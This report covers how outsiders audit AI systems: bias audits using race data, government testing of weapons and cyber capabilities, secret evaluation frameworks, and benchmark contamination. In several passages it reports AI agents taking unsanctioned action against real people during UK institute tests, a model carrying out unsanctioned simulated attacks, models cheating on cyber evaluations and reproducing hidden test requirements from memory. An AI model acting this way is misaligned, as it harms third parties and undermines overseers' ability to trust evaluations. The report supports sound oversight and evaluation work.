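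Airbnb and Meta have put related ideas into practice. In 2020 Airbnb announced Project Lighthouse, which it developed with the civil rights group Color Of Change to find out whether hosts turn away guests because of race. An outside contractor looks at guests' profile photographs and first names and records the race a viewer would probably perceive. Perceived race suits this question better than self-reported race, because a host who discriminates acts on what they see. In 2022 Airbnb reported that guests perceived as Black succeeded in booking 91.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white.

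In 2022, Meta began inviting some American Instagram users to state their race in a survey run by the polling company YouGov. Three universities and a technology company, Oasis Labs, each stored encrypted fragments of the answers and could work with Meta to compute totals from them.

| Arrangement | What the company sees | What the outside parties see |
|---|---|---|
| Veale and Binns's third party | Its own records and the findings | Group attributes and the decisions to be compared |
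| Kilbertus and colleagues' encrypted check | Ordinary user data, its own model and the result | The result, but neither the attributes nor the model |
| Airbnb's Project Lighthouse | Perceived race beside coarsened booking data, detached from accounts | Photographs and first names, but no booking records |
| Meta's Instagram survey | Totals for each group | YouGov sees the answers; the others hold unreadable fragments |

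All four arrangements keep the attribute separate from the customer's account, but the company still supplies the decisions or outcomes, so a custodian of race data cannot audit a company that refuses to hand them over. Airbnb and Meta also chose which disparities to measure and what to publish.

A voluntary survey will also understate the disparity if people who distrust Meta skip it and Instagram serves those people worse. Meta has used estimates of race where it could not depend on volunteers. After a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department over housing advertisements, it agreed to compare the people who saw an advertisement with the people eligible to see it, using the surname-and-address method with added noise to protect privacy. An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, checks the results.

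### Which audits survive limited data

Custodians must also decide how much data to release to an auditor. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits with data of varying quality to see which would mislead an auditor. They trained one model to predict reoffending among 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, and another to predict public health insurance coverage among 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State. They also altered the records to create versions with large racial gaps. For each audit, they compared an auditor's conclusions from degraded data with the results from complete data.

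| What the auditor received | Effect on the estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Totals for each group, with random noise | Usually reliable above 5,000 people, even with noise averaging about 20 people per count; with 1,000 people, the noise had to average about 2 |
| A small sample of individual records | Unreliable below about 1,000 people |
| Records without some of the model's inputs | Large gaps looked smaller; the insurance audit became unreliable after the loss of two or three minor inputs |
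| Records with more missing values for the disadvantaged group | Small gaps looked larger and large gaps slightly smaller |
| Synthetic records that imitate real ones | Every real gap looked smaller |
| Individual records and the model's design, but no access to the model or its predictions | As reliable as having the model's predictions, given enough extra records to rebuild the model |

Small samples could even show bias against the wrong group. When the parole model was actually 7 percentage points more likely to label Black people as future reoffenders, over 10% of samples of 1,000 people and a quarter of samples of 500 suggested that it disadvantaged white people.

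Synthetic data did worst. Zaccour and colleagues tried four programs for generating it, and one, PrivBayes, produced records in which treatment looked equal however large the real gap was. A company could release such data, appear cooperative and pass an audit it should fail.

Missing inputs matter when the auditor has to run the model on incomplete records. If the records already include the model's predictions, removing other columns does not change the measured gap between groups. A custodian can therefore attach the predictions first and share less personal information.

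Noisy totals protected people's privacy well and still measured gaps between groups accurately, which suits a custodian that doesn't want to share individual records. Group totals were also enough for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights to compare the Dutch tax authority's past fraud decisions on childcare benefits, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. But totals do not show why a gap exists, and the auditor cannot regroup people to look at, say, Black women separately. Zaccour and colleagues recommend publishing totals as a minimum, alongside secure access to individual records.

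In their simulations, the auditor knew everyone's race from the start. An auditor with only estimates of race would also face the errors of proxy inference.

### New York City's hiring law

Employers often do have records of group membership, and New York City's Local Law 144 was an attempt to use them. The law requires annual bias audits of hiring tools, and employers must publish a summary of each audit's results. The city has enforced it since July 2023.

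The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Federal guidance has long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio. The city's guidance also bars auditors from inferring missing race or sex, so applicants who decline to answer are left out of the comparison. This avoids errors from proxies, but the results again depend on who chooses to answer.

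For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the audits and applicant notices that the law requires. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and each employer judges whether its own tool does so. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or has ignored the law.

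Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results could also have stopped using the tool or decided that the law did not cover it. Wright and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations.

Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024). Auditors said they had difficulty getting data from employers and from the firms that sell the tools, and interviewees disagreed widely about who counted as an independent auditor.

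Enforcement depended largely on complaints, yet applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had received two complaints in two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

The New York law required a comparison of groups but left employers to decide whether it applied, and no regulator routinely collected the data. Its results therefore do not show that every mandate will fail. Mortgage lenders have much less discretion, since they must report every covered application in a standard form, whether or not they expect the figures to be favorable.

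### Europe's permission to use sensitive data

In the European Union, the obstacle is the General Data Protection Regulation, which generally prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so an audit that compares men with women is legally easier than one that compares ethnic groups.

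Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as legislators adopted it in 2024, created an exception for finding and correcting bias. It lets the provider of a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, process special-category data when this is strictly necessary. The provider must:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- limit reuse, secure the data and control who sees them;
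- keep the data from other parties;
- delete them after correcting the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- record why the processing was necessary.

The findings of Zaccour and colleagues would help a provider meet the first condition, because synthetic records hid the gaps an audit is supposed to find. The ban on passing data to other parties is harder to square with an outside audit. On a plain reading, a provider that relies on this exception can examine its own system but cannot give an independent auditor the ethnicity records behind its conclusion. The provider could still publish totals, and a separate custodian could collect data with people's explicit consent.

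The exception permits processing but does not oblige anyone to supply the data. A provider with no direct contact with the applicants its tool ranks still has to get their ethnicity from them or from employers, and the 2024 text did not give those employers the same permission. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to deployers, and to AI systems and models that are not high-risk. The proposal would also replace "strictly necessary" with "necessary" for high-risk providers. In January 2026 the EU's data-protection authorities recommended keeping "strictly necessary".

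## Government knowledge of weapons, biology and cyberattacks

An audit of whether a model could help someone build a weapon or shut down a power grid may depend on state secrets, and officials who pass these on can go to prison. The facts missing from a bias audit are usually more ordinary, such as an applicant's race, which a company can collect with a survey or estimate from surnames.

### Why a developer cannot judge these risks alone

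A tester needs good questions and a way to check the answers. To estimate danger from a test score, the tester also has to know what attackers can already do without the model and how many are trying. Governments have an advantage here, but it is much larger in some fields than in others.

The gap between what governments know and what AI developers know is largest for nuclear weapons, where an auditor's questions and their answers may both be secret. Even a list of the topics that matter is sensitive, because it shows an outsider where to look.

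In biology and chemistry, scientists have published much of the relevant knowledge, and developers can hire them to write and mark tests. Government defence laboratories may have unpublished results, but the bigger problem is that the test material is dangerous. A complete answer key for a test about making a pathogen would be a set of instructions, so every extra copy adds risk.

Developers can test a model's cyberattack abilities better than its weapons or biology abilities, because they can let it attack a practice network and see whether it gets in. They know less about real targets and attackers. An intelligence agency may know of unpublished software flaws and of techniques that foreign hackers already use. A model that rediscovers one of those techniques adds less danger than one that invents a new technique, and only someone who knows the existing techniques can tell which the model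 has done.

The risk from a model also depends on the number of attackers. Suppose a trial shows that a model raises a beginner's chance of completing a dangerous project from 1% to 3%. The model then adds one expected success if 50 groups attempt the project (50 × 0.02), but only 0.1 if five do. The developer can run the trial, but estimating the number of groups falls to intelligence agencies, whose estimate may also be poor.

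### Ways for a government to contribute

A government can run the test itself, lend experts who hold security clearances, or turn what it knows into something it can share.

A government that runs the test itself can keep its questions secret. Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) describes an early case, in which the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began trying in April 2024 to get dangerous nuclear information out of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed that this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret computing environment. The test needed such an environment because a secret typed into an ordinary chatbot would travel to the company's servers. The drawback of this secrecy is that the developer may learn that its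 model failed but not enough to fix it.

Cleared experts who work alongside a developer's testers can give faster feedback, but each verdict reveals some of what the experts know. If each right-or-wrong mark rules out half of the remaining possibilities, 20 marks can single out one design among about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). An expert may therefore have to give an overall score instead of marking each answer, which makes the feedback safer but less useful.

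The NNSA's later work with Anthropic is the best-documented attempt to turn secret knowledge into something shareable.

### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories much as a spam filter does, for conversations about nuclear technology. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how the two sides built it:

1. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment.
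2. They used what they had learned to write a list of "nuclear risk indicators", which separate possible weapons work from talk about energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that let them give it to Anthropic.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that could label conversations in real time.
4. Anthropic generated artificial test prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied, ran the classifier on them and sent back the results. The NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

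The NNSA could not reveal classified information, and Anthropic could not hand over its users' conversations. The artificial prompts let them test the classifier without doing either. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were right. These figures also reveal the make-up of the test. All the errors were missed weapons prompts, so if s is the share of prompts about weapons:

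(1 − 0.948) × s = 1 − 0.962, which gives s ≈ 0.73

So only about 80 of the 300 prompts would have been harmless. A classifier that flags none of 80 harmless prompts could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 3.7%, at the 95% confidence level.

Even a small false-alarm rate matters because, in real use, nearly everyone who mentions nuclear technology is harmless. Suppose a million harmless conversations and 100 dangerous ones mention it. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the classifier would flag 10,000 of the harmless conversations and about 95 of the dangerous ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the rate would have to be about 0.01%, and a test with 80 harmless prompts is far too small to measure a rate that low.

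Anthropic did see false alarms when it tried the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had people talking about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged deliberately alarming prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but those prompts were probably easier to catch than prompts from someone trying to hide a weapons project. Anthropic also cannot easily count the dangerous conversations the classifier misses in real traffic, because it would have to find them among the conversations that were not flagged.

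Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a more basic objection, arguing that the classifier is moot if Claude's training data never contained nuclear secrets (summarised in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan*). Her argument is weaker for models that can work out unpublished details from published science, and a model might also save a weapons programme time on work that is not secret. The NNSA's year of testing should have shown how much Claude could help, but Anthropic's announcement does not include the results, so it cannot settle the disagreement.

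The classifier is also narrower than an audit, because it identifies what users are talking about but does not assess whether the model's replies would help them. Anthropic planned to offer the method to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and suggested using it in other areas of national security. The method may be harder to apply to biology, because researchers use many of the same laboratory methods to develop vaccines and to study how pathogens cause harm.

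### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that runs its own tests and has some access to secret expertise. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists joint projects with the centre on how defenders can use advanced AI and how people should report ways around a model's safeguards.

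Developers take part in the UK AI Security Institute's testing by agreement. Google DeepMind has worked with the institute on testing its most capable models since the institute began in November 2023, according to *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). Under a December 2025 agreement, the company also shares models, data and ideas for joint research. The institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary too.

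For its first two years the institute shared results mainly with other parts of government and with AI companies, as the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models and was ready to publish the overall trends. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised them:

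- Models outperformed researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge.
- They helped people without training succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them.
- The length of some cyber tasks that models could finish alone was doubling roughly every eight months.

The institute has since published more often. In May 2026 it estimated the doubling time for cyber tasks at a few months. In July it found that recent open models, whose weights anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In October it published two biology studies. One tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information. If they could, this would undermine attempts to restrict access to those tools. The other found that removing dangerous material from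 the training data of open protein models worked, but that further training might undo the effect.

Some of this work does not require classified knowledge. A university could run the coding study, and private firms also measure hacking ability. The list of publications does not show which findings drew on classified knowledge, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much that knowledge adds. The institute's advantage may come partly from its money, staff and long relationships with developers.

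Government testers can also cause harm. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents it was testing had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. It had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools a real attacker would have. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports three changes: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a rethink of how it designs tests and their environments. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the institute was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October. Other testers could learn from the incident because the institute published what had gone wrong.

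### The American arrangement in 2026

American testing involves more agencies, and much less of it is public. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). The department's testing unit was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. *U.S. to evaluate upcoming models* describes TRAINS, a group under CAISI that brings together several agencies to test for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The government did not disclose the terms of the agreements.

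A month later the White House gave a different set of agencies the lead on cyber risk. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. Its section on frontier models makes the following arrangements:

- The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
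- Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners".
- Developers and the government work together to choose those partners, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
- The section does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

An earlier version of the order had a 90-day window, according to LaCasse in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*. The final version does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear tests. It also does not name CAISI, but it requires the agencies to consult the director of NIST.

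The order is somewhat unclear about what the NSA's director decides. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, interprets this as power over what the agencies share. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as power to decide which models are covered. Under either interpretation, the head of an intelligence agency controls an important part of the process.

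A White House official said that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House did not release it to the public. Exactly how the agencies now divide the work is therefore unclear, but the public record supports this outline:

| Risk | Agencies known to have a role | Basis |
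|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Treasury, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency; CAISI's TRAINS group | Executive order; May announcement |
| Biological and chemical | CAISI's TRAINS group | May announcement |
| Nuclear | NNSA, through its work with Anthropic | Anthropic's account from 2025 |

The administration has also reportedly asked developers to take new models to American testers before the UK institute. The executive order contains no such request. It puts the government's access ahead of release to "other trusted partners" but does not define that phrase, so it is unclear whether a foreign testing institute would qualify. If the report is right, the UK institute could lose testing time that was already limited in 2025, when it had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

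It is also debatable how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. Within two weeks of the order, the government temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, an episode that the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) calls chaotic. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A developer that expects the government to block its model may not feel free to decline a test.

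### The end of CAISI's public reports

CAISI used to publish some of its results, including security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports while agencies carried out the order (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story).

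Later events fit that account. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials, asking them to let CAISI publish again where possible. In the letter, which his office published in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argues that published findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August.

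At least one of CAISI's findings did reach the public, through a foreign partner. In July the UK institute published a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The assessment found that Kimi K3 trailed leading American closed models in hacking. Because the finding concerned a Chinese model, it does not show that CAISI could have published a similar one about an American model.

CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Chris Fall then resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director has been filling in. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's.

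The most serious question about CAISI's independence rests on anonymous testimony. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the request. Nobody has produced an altered finding, but outsiders would have little chance of spotting one without public reports.

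By then the government had renamed the unit the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October Trump had also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

### The lawsuit over the testing framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to get the framework. In September the government produced 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything of substance was blacked out. The first page showed little except that two officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, were involved.

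The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government later declined to produce key documents. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director sent the refusal in a letter, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer on the case, told Marcus that keeping the terms, criteria and reasons secret was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", as well as for avoidable mistakes. Her complaint is about the rules for testing and acting on models, not the test questions, and a government could publish those rules without telling anyone how to attack a network.

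### Whether anyone can check a secret test

The objection is serious because mistakes in testing are common. In July 2026 the UK institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has also found that letting agents use more computing power changes how capable they appear. A classified test could have the same faults. An agency might underrate a dangerous model because it stopped the test too early, and outside researchers could not point this out if they never saw the method.

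There is still a good case for some secrecy. Attackers could learn from published questions, which could also end up in a model's training data. A developer that knows the exact threshold can aim just below it. A detailed result might help criminals choose a model or help a foreign government find weak American systems. Budd asks for publication but accepts part of this case. In his letter, he praises the NSA's expertise and warns that adversaries could steal American technology or tamper with AI systems.

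These reasons apply to different parts of a test with different force:

| Part of the process | Reason for secrecy | What the government could still open up |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Could help attackers or contaminate training data | Number of questions and general subjects, with review by cleared outsiders |
| Method | Developers might train for the test | Number of attempts, tools, computing power and how testers mark answers |
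| Threshold | Developers might aim just below it | A general description, with outside confirmation that every company faces the same one |
| Results | Could point attackers to a useful model | A broad category for each model, after a delay if necessary |
| Rules for choosing trusted partners | No obvious security reason | The full criteria |

British practice suggests that publishing methods is feasible. The UK institute has released Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, along with many evaluations. It also publishes findings about named models. For example, it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Outsiders can examine the tools and dispute the findings even when the institute withholds some questions. Publication could still have done undetected harm, because an attacker who learned something from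 it would be unlikely to say so.

Outside reviewers with security clearances could check what has to stay secret. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers because their outside work is limited. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. It accepts that adding an assessor would take time and money.

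The proposal deals better with commercial pressure than with political pressure. The centres it names work under contract to the Defense Department, which also houses the NSA, so they would be reviewing part of their own customer. They could catch a badly written question or a faulty score, but they might hesitate to accuse senior officials of favouring a company. Congress is better placed to investigate favouritism, because members of its intelligence committees can see classified material and do not answer to the president. Those members would probably need technical help to judge the tests.

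An agency could also pair its secret test with an open substitute. Cleared testers could run both on, say, ten models and publish how closely the scores agree. If they agree well, independent researchers can use the substitute to check new models and question official verdicts that look odd. The scores might stop agreeing as models improve, so the testers would have to repeat the comparison. Secure enclaves may eventually let an agency run secret questions on a developer's private model, but someone would still have to vouch for the questions.

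Government test results are hardest to check independently in areas where secrecy is easy to justify. Several private firms and the UK institute run their own hacking tests, so an unusual finding from the NSA would at least stand out against theirs. Few people outside government can lawfully assess a model's answers about nuclear weapon design, so outside reviewers of those tests need security clearances.

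American policymakers now want more outside auditors. Hashim and colleagues report that the Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Two of the three main bills in Congress would rely on independent verification organisations, while the third, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Illinois law will require developers to open their own files to an auditor, but only the government can grant the security clearances that private auditors would need to check the classified tests.

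## Researchers' unpublished problems, reserved tests and private working material

A test question can be secret without being classified. A physicist's notebook may contain a calculation that nobody else has seen, and a start-up may have code that it never published. An auditor can use either without a security clearance, but must persuade the owner to share it and then keep it out of the next model's training data.

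### How test questions get into training data

Contamination usually happens like this:

1. Researchers publish a test so that others can use and check it.
2. Other people copy the questions into forums, papers and code collections, often with the answers.
3. A developer gathers text from the web to train a model. It may filter out the original test but miss copies that someone has reworded or translated.
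4. Training adjusts the model to predict each next word of this text, including the answer that follows each question.
5. When a tester later asks the same question, the model can produce the answer from memory.

Some researchers add a "canary string", a unique run of characters, to their files so that developers can find the files and exclude them from training data. This stops working once someone copies a question without the string.

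A reserved test avoids the first step, but the tester usually still has to send the questions to the developer's servers. Encryption protects the questions in transit, but the server normally has to decrypt them before the model can answer, and the developer can then keep a copy. Withholding the answer key gives limited protection, because a strong model's replies may contain the right answers.

According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, this is why the organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, gave OpenAI's o3 only a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set. A developer can promise not to store the questions, as signatories of the EU code do, but the tester usually cannot check.

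### How much contamination raises scores

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Models trained on ten copies or fewer did about as badly as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to about zero. The models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics they could apply to other problems.

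One hundred copies made up about 2% of the training text of the largest model, which had 344 million parameters, and about a fifth of the smallest model's. Leading models train on trillions of words, so the same 100 copies would be a far smaller share. The small models also could not solve the problems unaided, so the experiment could not measure the effect on a model that can nearly solve a problem and might need only a partly memorized hint.

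OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a test of whether leading models had seen the benchmark's tasks in training. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from public software projects. In each task, the model reads a description of a problem and writes a fix, which must pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. Each reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. This shows that the models had seen those tasks in training, but it does not show how much their scores rose as a result.

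A model's memory helps it most when a test is faulty. In one task, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not ask for, so a programmer working only from the description would probably have failed. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the setting and roughly when the project had introduced it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cites an audit in which an agent stated hidden requirements in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor never did. The agent kept following those requirements even after the task had changed to contradict them.

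Testers can estimate the effect by subtracting a model's score on a similar private test from its score on the public one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of 20 models in which the gap reached 16 points, but warns that this does not establish a similar gap for large programming tasks. A gap can also arise when a developer tries many changes to an agent and keeps those that raise its public score, because this fits the agent to the test even if no question enters the training data.

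AI agents do not always score lower on new problems than on public ones. In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), three agents did at least as well on newly generated electrical engineering problems as on the public ones. The best agents scored close to full marks on both, which left little room for a difference.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes marking every leaked question wrong. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 15 of those 80 had leaked, its adjusted score is 65. This score might be too low, since the model might have solved some of the 15 without having seen them.

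### Private company code

To build a test on code that developers were unlikely to have, the data company Scale AI bought code from start-ups. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divided 1,865 programming tasks into three sets:

- 731 public tasks from 11 open-source projects;
- 276 private tasks from 18 start-ups' code, for which Scale publishes only the scores;
- 858 held-out tasks from 12 other open-source projects, for which it publishes neither tasks nor scores.

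They chose open-source projects whose licences might discourage developers from training on the code. Such a licence is a much weaker barrier than keeping the code off the internet.

When the test came out, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the private ones, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. GPT-5 solved 23.1% and 14.9%. Models have since improved on both sets, but most still do worse on the private code. The table shows Scale's scores for four newer models, as recorded in September 2026 by Morph, which sells access to coding models. Scale ran these models with the same agent software on both sets.

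| Model | Public tasks solved | Private tasks solved | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

The margins of error are three to four points for the public scores and about six for the private ones. Chance could explain the gap for Claude Opus 4.6, but probably not the gaps for the other three. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that month, had no score on either set.

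Comparisons between public and private scores can be misleading for older models. GPT-5 is now listed at 41.8% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the private ones, a gap of 27 points. Its public score was 23.1% at launch and probably rose because the agent was later allowed to work longer and spend more. The private score seems to date from the earlier runs.

Even a fair comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from contamination, because start-ups' code may be harder to work with. The 858 held-out tasks would make a better control, since Scale chose them to resemble the public ones. If models did much worse on the held-out tasks than on the public ones, difficulty would be a less likely explanation. But the held-out projects are public, so models may have trained on their code even if they haven't seen the tasks.

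### Unpublished physics problems

Researchers can supply fresh problems from their own work. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 theoretical physics problems in *TheoPhysEval* whose answers, as far as they knew, nobody had published. A specialist could typically solve one in about a day or less. Some contributors used unpublished results from their notes. More often, contributors changed a calculation from a recent paper so that the published answer no longer applied. One problem, for example, is a black hole calculation changed from five dimensions to four.

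GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web search, at an average cost of under $3 each, and 46 without it. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. Many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers, so Chandra and colleagues concluded that the models had memorised much of the physics literature. The test therefore measures how well a model can apply known methods to a new case, not whether it can invent methods.

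The problems were not completely secret. Some experts had used AI tools while solving them, so a developer's servers may already have processed parts of the answers. One of the project's two coordinators works at Google DeepMind, whose Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the models tested and solved 34 problems. The researchers have since published all 50 problems, so readers can examine them, but future models can also be trained on them.

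Chandra and colleagues also advised contributors to publish any important result instead of donating it. A researcher who has solved a major open problem gains far more from a paper than from a test question, so tests of this kind will tend to contain less important results. The contributors received no prize for originality, but they became co-authors, a reward that academics value.

### Mistakes in the answer key

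The first marking of TheoPhysEval counted several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers as wrong. When the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model's answers turned out to be right.

Errors like these matter more as models improve. If four of the 50 answers in a key are wrong, a perfect model scores 46, the same as a model that makes four real mistakes and is graded with a correct key. Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise a model's score but never lower it, so a careful tester would also recheck some of those marked right.

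Public tests have faulty answer keys too, but outsiders can find the faults. In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, partly because it had found much less contamination there. By July it had withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. In one, the instructions showed a single space at the start of a line, but the hidden test required two. Other tests were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

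The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The tests for those tasks may have been too easy, or the model may have memorized requirements that the instructions left out.

OpenAI examined only the public tasks. Scale built the private tasks in a similar way, so they may have similar faults, but outsiders cannot check them. A tester with a private answer key can reduce this problem by having a second expert solve each question without seeing the answer. It can also publish questions it no longer uses, so that others can judge their quality.

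### Who controls a reserved test

A company may have access to an unpublished test of its own models. This was the complaint about FrontierMath, a collection of hard, unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved no more than 2%. Epoch disclosed only after OpenAI's report that OpenAI had paid for the work. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and many of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about its role.

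Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open with the contributors, and it prepared 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for instance by learning which branches of mathematics to practise or by choosing the version of a model that scores best. The public release of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This does not show that OpenAI's earlier, higher score was dishonest, because the released model was a different version and OpenAI may have used more computing power in its own run. The gap is still a reason for buyers and regulators to want someone other than the developer to hold the questions and run the test.

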